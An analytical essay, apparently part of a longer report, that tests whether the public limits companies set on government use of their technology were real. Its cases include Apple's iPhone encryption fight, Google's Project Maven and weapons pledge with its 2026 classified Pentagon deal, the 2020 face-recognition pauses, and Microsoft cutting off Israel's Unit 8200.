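The prosecutors had told Pym that only Apple could help. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) concluded that this was an honest mistake. The FBI had no way into the phone when its director, James Comey, testified to Congress in February and March 2016. The inquiry found no false testimony, but the bureau had not pursued every option.

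An FBI unit that extracts evidence from devices, mostly for criminal cases, had led the search for a way into the phone. It asked other parts of the government what techniques they already had, but did not ask them to check with their outside vendors. The head of a second unit, which worked with classified techniques, began calling his vendors only after a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He knew one of them was almost 90% of the way to a solution. By his account, the vendor prioritized the work at his request and demonstrated the result on 20 March, but the FBI said the vendor had finished the work unprompted.

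The head of the first unit was unhappy that the case against Apple could not go on, and asked his colleague, "Why did you do that for?" Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, had regarded the phone as the "poster child" for the bureau's difficulties with encryption. She worried that the unit head had kept quiet about a way to unlock the phone in order to win a ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden one, but wrote that the unit head "may not have been interested in researching all possible solutions".

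EFF (2018), a digital rights group that had sided with Apple, saw the inquiry as support for its suspicion that the FBI cared more about a legal precedent than about the phone. That goes somewhat beyond the findings, which concern one unit chief's attitude and a good deal of poor communication. Still, the findings make Apple's fear of a precedent look reasonable, especially alongside the other pending requests. An outsider can't tell from them whether Apple was also thinking of its sales.

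The vendor's success also shows how little Apple's limit protected the data on this phone. The limit covered only what Apple itself would do, so it didn't stop the FBI from getting in with the vendor's help. Apple was still in a much stronger position on the enforcement test than a developer that has handed a model over to a closed military network, because Apple controlled the signing key and nobody could make it break its rule unnoticed.

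### China, backups and Britain

How to interpret Apple's later conduct depends on what the limit was. Cook's letter stated a narrow limit, that Apple would not build a tool to defeat its own security, and a broader principle, that the contents of a customer's iPhone were none of Apple's business. Apple is not known to have broken the narrow limit, but it has been much less consistent about the principle.

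In mainland China, a local company runs iCloud and stores users' photos and documents inside the country, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community. For standard iCloud accounts elsewhere, Apple keeps the encryption keys in its data centres, so it can answer lawful demands for the data. If the Chinese service works the same way, the authorities there can make such demands too. Apple can fairly reply that it gives American investigators iCloud data under a warrant and treats China no differently. But Cook had warned Americans about what a government might do with access to their private lives, and China's courts are a far weaker check on its government.

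Backups were also a gap in the United States, because Apple could read the copies of well-protected phones stored on its servers. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to close this gap after the FBI objected, though it could not establish that the objection was the reason. The durability test is meant to detect this kind of quiet concession, made after the publicity has passed. Apple eventually closed the gap at the end of 2022, when it began to offer Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's own devices, as the news agency UNB reported. This is evidence against the FBI having won a lasting private deal.

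Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue a technical capability notice, which secretly orders a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a British demand for access to encrypted iCloud data. TechRadar's *We will never build a backdoor* (2025) reported that Apple stopped offering its new encryption feature to new users in Britain on 21 February. Apple said on its support page that it had "never built a backdoor or master key" and never would. The change removed the option of full encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes, but not for messages and health records.

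Apple's choice, to withdraw the product that a government wants changed, is missing from the earlier model of refusal. Suppose a company loses w by withdrawing the product. If it complies instead, a positioner loses a, the business lost by breaking its vow, and a constrained company loses a + k. Either company loses L − R by refusing outright. If w is smaller than both a and L − R, both kinds of company withdraw the product, and an outsider learns nothing about k. TechRepublic's *Apple Breaks Silence on UK Probe* cites Washington Post reporting that most users never turn the feature on, so w was probably small for Apple.

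Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, wrote that Apple appeared to have "effectively complied" by withdrawing the feature. That fairly describes what new British customers lost, but Apple has kept fighting. Britain reportedly withdrew its first notice and issued a second that covered only British users. Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, reported that Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, to challenge the second notice. Apple could have left the feature switched off in that one country without suing, so the lawsuit is better evidence of a real limit than the withdrawal was, although Apple also has a commercial reason to stop other governments from copying Britain.

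On 19 November 2026 the tribunal rejected the government's argument that merely confirming the notice's existence would harm national security, and confirmed that Apple had received one. Schneier (2026) remarked in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* that "we all kind of knew this". The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. The government says that the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police, and that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". Hegseth made the same argument more harshly when he complained about Anthropic's "veto power".

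British customers who turned the feature on before February 2025 still have it. Apple cannot switch it off remotely. It has said they will have to switch it off themselves to keep their accounts, but it had set no deadline by late November 2026.

### How a sales pitch can bind a company

The prosecutors in 2016 treated Apple's commercial motive as a reason to take its objection less seriously. That may have been right as a legal argument about burdens, but it was the wrong way to predict what Apple would do. After launching iOS 8, Apple had told customers that it could not get into phones running the new system. Building software to do so, in the most closely watched case of its kind, would have damaged a selling point of every iPhone. In the model, the advertising raised the value of a.

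Apple's refusal could have been commercially motivated and still have been a real limit. A commercial motive may even be more dependable than conviction, since a new chief executive inherits the company's customers but may not share the previous one's beliefs. As with any public vow, though, we can't tell from Apple's firmness in 2016 how much of it came from conviction.

A limit that depends on a company's business model holds only if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Customers have to care about the promise, find out when the company breaks it, and have somewhere else to go. Once the court order to hack an iPhone was public, customers clearly cared and would have found out if Apple complied. Apple was much less likely to lose sales over the location of a server in China or an optional setting that most people had never used. An AI company's business model will bind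 it in the same way only if customers chose its AI because of the limit and could tell if a military user was crossing it.

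## Google, Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons depended on its employees, whereas Apple had customers who could leave if it broke its word. Employees pushed Google into making the promise in 2018, and the company dropped it in 2025. A year later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and staff protested again, this time without success.

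### The Maven contract

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find and label objects in drone video. Trope describes this work as Google's job. The military used the results in choosing targets, but the software did not aim or fire anything.

Most of what outsiders know about Google's thinking comes from The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Google won the Project Maven work in 2017 after what Aileen Black, a member of its defence sales team, called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon promised not to mention Google without the company's approval. In October 2017 a Google team visited a drone base in California to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the software. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018.

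By the end of May more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against the contract, according to VentureBeat (2018), and later reports put the total at roughly 4,000. The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and swear off "warfare technology". They appealed to the company's core values and warned that the work "puts Google's reputation at risk" (The Intercept, 2019). About a dozen people resigned, though Fortune (2018) reported dozens.

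Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The previous September, Black had told colleagues that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and that she expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. The Intercept treated the last figure as Google's future revenue, but Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. If so, and if Google kept its initial share, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year, still far more than Greene's figure suggested.

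Black also linked Maven to a much larger contract to move the Pentagon's computing to the cloud. She wrote that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" the security certification of Google's cloud and called this "priceless".

The emails also dealt with publicity. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the contract was "red meat to the media". She didn't know what would happen if reporters began writing that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Google had been promoting the idea of humanistic AI, and she wanted colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images". Black thought the news would get out anyway and preferred to release it on Google's terms.

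These emails count against Google under the private-record test. Its staff heard a smaller number than its sales team was using, and the executives discussed how the work would look rather than whether to do it. But they were discussing how to announce a deal that Google had already signed, so publicity was bound to come up. They also wrote the emails nine months before Google made any promise about weapons, so the emails are good evidence of why Google kept Maven quiet but weaker evidence of what it meant by the promise.

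### What Google promised, and what it gave up

On 7 June 2018 Google published a set of AI principles. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes the section headed "Applications we will not pursue". The section ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury, and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Petitioners had asked Google to cancel its Maven contract. Google instead decided not to renew it, so it could still collect the initial fee.

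Google does badly on the prior-record test because it had no published rule against weapons work when it took the Maven contract. It wrote one only after the press reported the contract and thousands of employees objected.

The principles ruled out things that the Pentagon wanted and the law allowed, but they were narrower than they sounded. They might not have ruled out Maven, because Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that labels objects in a video is to save analysts' time. Google may therefore have done more than its own principles required when it gave up the renewal.

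Whether Google expected to lose money by giving up the Maven contract depends on how much the protest was costing it. If replacing an engineer who resigned cost $1 million, the dozen resignations would have cost $12 million, nearly as much as Google's first 18 months of revenue from Maven. Google would have had to expect about 125 resignations a year for their cost to outweigh a contract worth $125 million a year, which was plausible given the thousands of signatures on the petition. A company with no objection to weapons work might have made the same choice in order to keep its engineers.

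Google's choice did harm its relationship with the Pentagon later. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 after staff protests. Google can't have foreseen how long the resentment would last, but it must have known in 2018 that withdrawing would annoy the Pentagon, which had a $10 billion cloud contract to award.

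The Pentagon was able to continue Maven. Palantir and other contractors, until recently including Anthropic, took over the work, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

### Two reasons for leaving the JEDI contest

Google announced in October 2018 that it would not bid on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract were beyond the government certifications it held.

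Turner mentions only the principles and treats the withdrawal as proof that they once constrained Google. But if Google could not have won without the certifications it lacked, it would have stayed out regardless of its principles. The contract was worth $10 billion over ten years, so Google gave up an expected $3 billion in revenue if its chance of winning was 30%, but only $200 million if it was 2%, before subtracting the cost of preparing a bid. Even with a 2% chance, it could tell its staff that it had turned down a $10 billion contract.

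The second reason also means an outsider should update less on the withdrawal. In the earlier example, a constrained company refused 90% of the time and a positioner 30%, so a refusal raised the probability that the company was constrained from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that the certifications were decisive, in which case both kinds of company would withdraw. The constrained company then withdraws 97% of the time and the positioner 79%, so the probability rises only to 0.55.

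However, a company can obtain certifications it lacks, and a year earlier the Pentagon had been speeding up Google's. If Google stopped pursuing them because it no longer wanted military work, its lack of certifications followed from its first reason and shouldn't weaken the signal. No public record establishes whether this happened.

Google had a reason other than honesty to mention the certifications, which a company seeking only public approval would have left out. It was also addressing investors and the Pentagon, and a supplier offends a customer less by lacking the right certifications than by disapproving of what the customer does.

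### Nimbus and the end of the pledge

Google later took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel. The project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and its leading weapons manufacturers, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. When employees protested against Nimbus in 2024, Google fired more than two dozen of them.

Many of those employees thought that Nimbus betrayed the 2018 principles. Read literally, it may not have, because the rule was about a technology's main purpose, and a general cloud service is not a weapon even when an arms company rents it. This is a weakness by the real-exclusion test, because Google could keep its rule and still sell weapons makers the same tools it sold everyone else. Modern AI models are also general tools, so the rule would have become less useful even if Google had never changed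 it.

Google removed the prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who led its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Turner, who worked there as a research scientist, writes that Hassabis justified the change by the need to work with governments so that democratic values would win out. Google would now ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis told staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Turner replied that nobody can violate a principle of deciding when the time comes. He is right on this point, because the new text leaves each decision to management, whereas the old one gave employees something specific to hold the company to.

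Five months later the Pentagon awarded Google and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage", according to contract papers that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. That was eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms and a year before the government punished Anthropic, so Google can't have been responding to either. More likely, it saw rivals winning defence work and wanted to compete for it.

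Another promise is still formally in place. In 2018 DeepMind signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it as individuals. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The classified agreement of 2026

Tom's Hardware reported that in February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google was also negotiating to put its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

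Staff tried to stop the second deal. About 250 of them, by Turner's count, signed a petition asking Dean to intervene. Dean had criticised mass surveillance in public, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and called for an internal review body, which would report each year to the company's AI staff on any cases where executives had overruled it. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

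On 27 April, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of AI researchers had written to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Within days, more than 600 employees had signed the letter, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes their argument that the only way to keep Google from being associated with extreme harms was "to reject any classified workloads". Google signed the deal at four o'clock on the afternoon of 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

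The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms of the agreement. Google confirmed that it had amended its existing contract, but Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the wording. The reported terms let the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose". The two sides agree that the system isn't intended for mass surveillance at home, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", and that it "should not be used" for either. But the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

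These terms do very badly on the enforcement test. Transformer reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out that "should not", unlike "shall not", puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Even if the wording were binding, someone would still have to decide how much oversight is appropriate, and Google cannot overrule the government on that. The clause on safety settings goes further, because it apparently obliges Google to loosen the limits built into its models wherever they block a lawful use.

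In a public statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to a consensus that AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The statement accurately describes the contract, but a reader who didn't know the other clauses would probably take it for a red line. Google had signed a contract that lets the customer interpret the limit, which is the kind of contract the enforcement test is meant to identify.

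Google had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The government had just designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Turner had warned colleagues that Google's antitrust cases gave the administration another way to hurt the company. Its rivals were also signing. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, to use their technology on classified networks. A company with a real but limited objection might have signed under those conditions. But fear doesn't fully explain the weak wording. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that legal experts said the terms looked more permissive than those OpenAI had obtained from the Pentagon two months earlier.

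The protests have continued. The open letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May. Turner left over the deal, and a Google director did the same in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October over the company's military contracts with the United States and Israel. The BBC reported a backlash among some staff that month, and its interviewees included people who had recently resigned from DeepMind (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

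London staff are also trying to form a union. Gizmodo reported that they want a commitment from Google not to develop weapons or surveillance that violates human rights, and a right to refuse work on ethical grounds. After talks with management failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that can order a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had "acted in good faith from the outset", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reported on 1 December that a vote among about 1,200 employees was coming soon.

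### Staff protest as evidence

An employee's resignation over a contract is evidence of the employee's own sincerity. Liguori gave up her job, and her contract barred her from expressing negative opinions of DeepMind for the rest of her life, so an outsider can be fairly sure that she meant what she said. But her resignation doesn't show whether Google's executives ever believed in the pledge.

Employees can also be useful witnesses because they see more of a company than outsiders do, but at Google they saw less than one might expect. In 2018 they had only Greene's $9 million figure until someone leaked the emails. In 2026 many learned of the deal from news stories that colleagues passed around. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from that episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. So most of the people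 who signed letters in April 2026 probably knew little more about the contract than newspaper readers did.

Turner writes that senior managers told him privately throughout March that Google wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. Transformer reports the same from a DeepMind researcher, who may be Turner, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent. If the accounts are accurate, the managers were either trying to calm people down or believed in a limit that the people above them did not. People within a large company can disagree, so Dean's support for Anthropic's case may have been sincere and still have given outsiders little evidence of what Pichai would sign.

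The 2018 petition had about four times as many signatures as the 2026 letter, but this doesn't mean that four times as many employees objected. By 2026 staff had seen Google fire the Nimbus protesters, and some hadn't heard of the letter. When protest becomes more dangerous, fewer people take part, so each signature is stronger evidence of conviction and silence is weaker evidence of consent.

Protest can also change the company's behaviour. In the model of refusal, the resignation of senior staff was one of the harms, k, that a company might suffer by crossing its line. As long as losing employees would hurt the company, their threats to leave make a limit real, even for executives who don't care about it. After 2018, layoffs weakened the position of ordinary engineers at Google, and companies began to hope that AI could replace some of them. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that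 automation was making it harder to mount the kind of pressure that had ended the Maven contract.

Bargaining power also became more concentrated. Turner reckoned that Google wouldn't care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but that ten hard-to-replace researchers might move Pichai, and that Dean might do it alone. Nobody knows if he was right, because there is no public sign that Dean threatened to leave before the deal. Dean left in August, the same month Hassabis went from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) covered both moves as part of wider trouble at the laboratory. Turner took Dean's exit as honouring the 2018 pledge, but conceded that no public information ties it to the Pentagon.

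The London staff may still have some power. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the union, writes that DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years. After Liguori published her contract, the company began considering how to amend the lifelong ban on criticism. A right to refuse military work, written into a collective agreement, would be harder for Google to withdraw than a page on its website. The company's lawyers argue that a union may bargain over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes.

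### Was the pledge ever real?

On the less flattering reading, Google was managing its image from the start. It took the Maven contract, hid it, understated its value to staff, and adopted a principle only after thousands of them had complained. It then worded the principle loosely enough to allow Nimbus, and got credit for withdrawing from a contest it may have had little chance of winning. It deleted the principle when defence work became more attractive.

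The other reading is that Google accepted a real limit and later found it too damaging to its business. It gave up a growing contract and hurt its standing with the Pentagon for years. It kept the rule for more than six and a half years, longer than one would expect if the rule were only for publicity. The written ban was already gone when Google left the drone contest in 2026, so something else inside the company was still ruling out some weapons work. By then Google was competing with companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had punished the one company that had not.

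On both readings, Google would be expected to drop the pledge once keeping it became a disadvantage, so the events of 2025 and 2026 do little to show which is right. The earlier evidence favours the first reading as an account of what the executives believed, because they never showed that they would turn down weapons work without pressure. But the pledge constrained Google more than the first reading implies while its staff could enforce it. A limit can bind a company whose leaders don't believe in it, and Google's probably did in 2018. It was a poor guide to what the company would do after those employees lost their leverage.

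The drone contest is the best evidence against this view, since Google seems to have made that decision without a public campaign. But an ethics review can do little under the new agreement. Reviewers could object to the contest because it was plainly about weapons, whereas nobody has to describe a project to Google before the Pentagon uses a general model for it on a classified network.

Outsiders know how Google's executives discussed Maven only because someone leaked their emails. No similar record has emerged from the weeks before Google deleted the pledge, and in September 2026 Biddle was still waiting for the government to release the company's classified contract.

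## Face recognition for police, and cloud services for Israel's Unit 8200

Google's weapons pledge ruled out a kind of work without naming a customer. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made similar promises in June 2020, when they stepped back from supplying face recognition to American police. In September 2025 Microsoft took the less common step of switching off some services to a specific customer, an Israeli intelligence unit, after finding evidence for parts of a press report that the unit was storing mass surveillance data in Microsoft's cloud.

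### Four days in June 2020

Face recognition software compares a picture of a face with a database and returns likely matches. Sheriff's deputies in Washington County, Oregon, used it to check surveillance images against past mug shots (Courthouse News, 2020).

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, and protests spread across the United States. On 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress about racial justice and mentioned that IBM had dropped its face recognition products. Amazon announced a pause on 10 June. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, followed with his company's own promise on 11 June (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The three promises differed a good deal in scope.

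| Company | What it said it would stop | For how long | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software to anyone | No end date | Support for existing clients |
| Amazon | Police use of its product, Rekognition | One year | Groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children |
| Microsoft | Selling face recognition to US police departments | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" | Every other kind of customer |

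Microsoft gave up the least. Smith said in the same interview that the company did not currently supply the software to any US police department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft therefore had no contract to cancel, though it may have lost future sales. Police elsewhere wanted face recognition, and the law allowed it in most of the country, so the promise did restrict what Microsoft could sell.

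Amazon did have police customers, but their spending on Rekognition probably mattered little to a company with sales of about $280 billion in 2019. Outsiders can't see the amount because Amazon reports its cloud business as a single segment, but police forces would have had to spend $28 million a year on the product to account for a ten-thousandth of those sales. It was also unclear whether the pause covered federal law enforcement. Courthouse News reported that Amazon did not answer when reporters asked. Amazon's statement, which Input's *Amazon has placed a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* quotes, explicitly exempted organisations that help to rescue trafficked people, such as Thorn.

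IBM's promise was the broadest, since it covered every customer and had no end date. Krishna's letter, reproduced in Bernoff's *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, limited the promise to "general purpose" software, which could leave room for a system built for one client. ASIS International, citing Axios, reported in *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* that IBM also kept supporting clients who already used its products. A company might drop a whole product line out of conviction or because it isn't selling, and we can't tell from the letter which was true of IBM. Krishna also condemned the use of face recognition "offered by other vendors" for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*), but IBM gave up nothing by criticising its competitors' products.

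The pauses do poorly on the expected-cost test because these losses were small and the companies could gain a lot in June 2020. Protesters were asking how the police used technology, and once IBM had acted, any large company that kept selling risked becoming the next target. A company concerned only with public relations would have made the same announcements, so they should barely change an outsider's estimate of the companies' sincerity.

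Amazon's earlier conduct should lower that estimate somewhat. The American Civil Liberties Union revealed in 2018 that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police and campaigned against the sales for two years (ACLU (2020) remarked on how long the company had taken). Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji published research in 2018 and 2019 that found racial and gender bias in Rekognition, and investors also pressed Amazon to stop, according to Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon's own employees objected too. The company kept selling until the protests, and it did not explain why it acted then (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). It did say that Congress seemed ready to regulate face recognition and that a year might give lawmakers time to do so. Advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020,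 *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

Amazon then did better on durability than its critics might have expected. In May 2021 it extended the one-year pause indefinitely when it could easily have let it expire, and the ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed the decision. The extension came a week before the anniversary of Floyd's death, when resuming sales to police would have drawn bad press, so R was still fairly high, though lower than in June 2020.

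### What the pauses were good for

People who defended the pauses had a reasonable case, and most of it doesn't depend on what the executives believed. Police forces that had been using Rekognition lost a working product. If face recognition leads to false arrests, a force that stops using it makes fewer, whether Amazon acted on principle or feared a boycott.

The pauses also strengthened calls for a law. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* welcomed all three announcements and urged Congress and the states to prohibit police use. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020) noted that Microsoft had been asking for federal legislation since 2018, which is the best evidence that Smith held his position before that week. A promise to stay out of a market until a law passes also gives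 police forces that want the product a reason to support one.

A company sincerely worried about face recognition might well prefer a law to its own promise, because police can get around a promise by buying from someone else. Specialist suppliers still sold them face recognition after the big companies left. But a company that wanted to sell to police with less criticism would also ask for a law, hoping for a mild one. Smith's wording didn't show which kind of law he wanted, since Microsoft would decide whether a new law was sufficiently "grounded in human rights". Congress still hadn't passed a law on police face recognition when Amazon extended its pause in 2021.

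### The recordings in the Netherlands

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence service, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that it was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, according to *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published by one of the partners, +972 Magazine.

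The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customised area within Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Some said the recordings helped to plan deadly airstrikes and find pretexts for arrests. Several also said the recordings had saved Israeli lives by revealing attacks in advance.

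The leaked documents are useful for the private-record test. In 2023 Microsoft estimated that the partnership would earn hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and its staff called it "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. The documents summarising the 2021 meeting did not mention Palestinians. Smith later wrote that Microsoft had insisted for more than two decades that it would not help with mass surveillance of civilians. If so, one would expect someone to have asked what an intelligence agency planned to store when it proposed moving up to 70% of its data, including top secret material.

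A Microsoft spokesperson told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company was unaware of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli army went further and denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing any data. The army's denial is hard to accept, because Microsoft had already said in May that it sold the defence ministry cloud and AI services.

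### How to find a breach without opening the files

Microsoft had already investigated complaints from staff and the public before the Guardian's report. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) published the results of an internal review and an outside firm's fact-finding. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or that anyone had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. Nine days after the Guardian's report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again.

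The second review was limited because Microsoft promises customers that it will not read what they store. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told staff on 25 September that nobody had opened the ministry's files. The investigators instead used Microsoft's own business records, including its accounts, internal documents, emails and messages.

A cloud company charges by use, so its records show how much storage a customer uses, in which country, and which AI services it runs. The leaked documents suggested that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. If it were all recorded calls, that would be about 40 hours for each of the roughly five million Palestinians in the two territories. Few other kinds of intelligence would need so much space.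 Emails can show what employees thought the space was for. One intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were never told exactly, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out".

Smith wrote that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This is a weaker claim than confirming what was in the files. Microsoft dealt with the remaining doubt by asking the ministry, its customer. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but does not say that the ministry did so.

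Microsoft does much better here on the enforcement test than Google or Anthropic could under their military contracts. It interpreted the term itself, and because the data was on its own machines, it could see part of what the customer was doing and act on it without going to court. Anthropic can neither see nor stop what the government does with a model it has handed over. Microsoft would have been able to see almost as little if the unit had kept its recordings on military servers. It acknowledged in May 2025 that it cannot see how customers use software on their own equipment, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

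The term also passes the real-exclusion test, because it prohibited something that a paying customer wanted badly. The army maintained that its arrangements with companies were lawful and legally supervised.

### What Microsoft lost, and what it kept selling

If the "hundreds of millions" in the 2023 estimate meant $300 million, or $60 million a year, the unit would have supplied about 0.02% of Microsoft's revenue, which was about $280 billion in the year to June 2025. Against that, Microsoft faced angry employees, worried investors and European privacy law, under which regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for some violations. For Microsoft, that would be about $11 billion. Fines of that size are rare, but even a 1% chance of one would be an expected loss of $110 million, almost two years of revenue from the unit.

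By September 2025, then, a company with no objection to surveillance would have had good reason to cut the unit off. Microsoft deserves a little more credit under the expected-cost test than this arithmetic suggests, because it could foresee that other Israeli military units would be reluctant to rely on a supplier that had cut one of them off. That seems to have happened. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry expected to renew a smaller contract with Microsoft at the end of the year.

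Microsoft kept its other business with the ministry, and its final report says that it still provides software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. Smith told staff that the decision did not affect Microsoft's work on Israel's cybersecurity. EFF complained that Microsoft had not explained which services it had suspended, so outsiders can't check how much of the unit's work the decision affected. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (October 2025) includes a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

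As far as outsiders can tell, the decision did not end the surveillance either. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli officials told local media the unit had expected the move, backed up its data beforehand and suffered no operational damage. The officials had reason to say this whether or not it was true. But the Guardian also reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after its August article, and its sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, 2026). Globes wrote that Amazon and Google, which won Israel's Nimbus contract, are believed to have accepted terms that make it hard for them to cancel. If so, the recordings may now be with a supplier that would find it harder than Microsoft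 did to cut off the unit's access.

Some evidence suggests that the restrictions caused difficulties. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that they were complicating the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attacks. He had asked the court to halt authentication of six recordings that prosecutors were using against him.

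### Protests and dismissals

Microsoft had rejected its employees' demands before. In 2019 some of them called on it to drop a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what a soldier sees. Nadella refused, saying the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect them.

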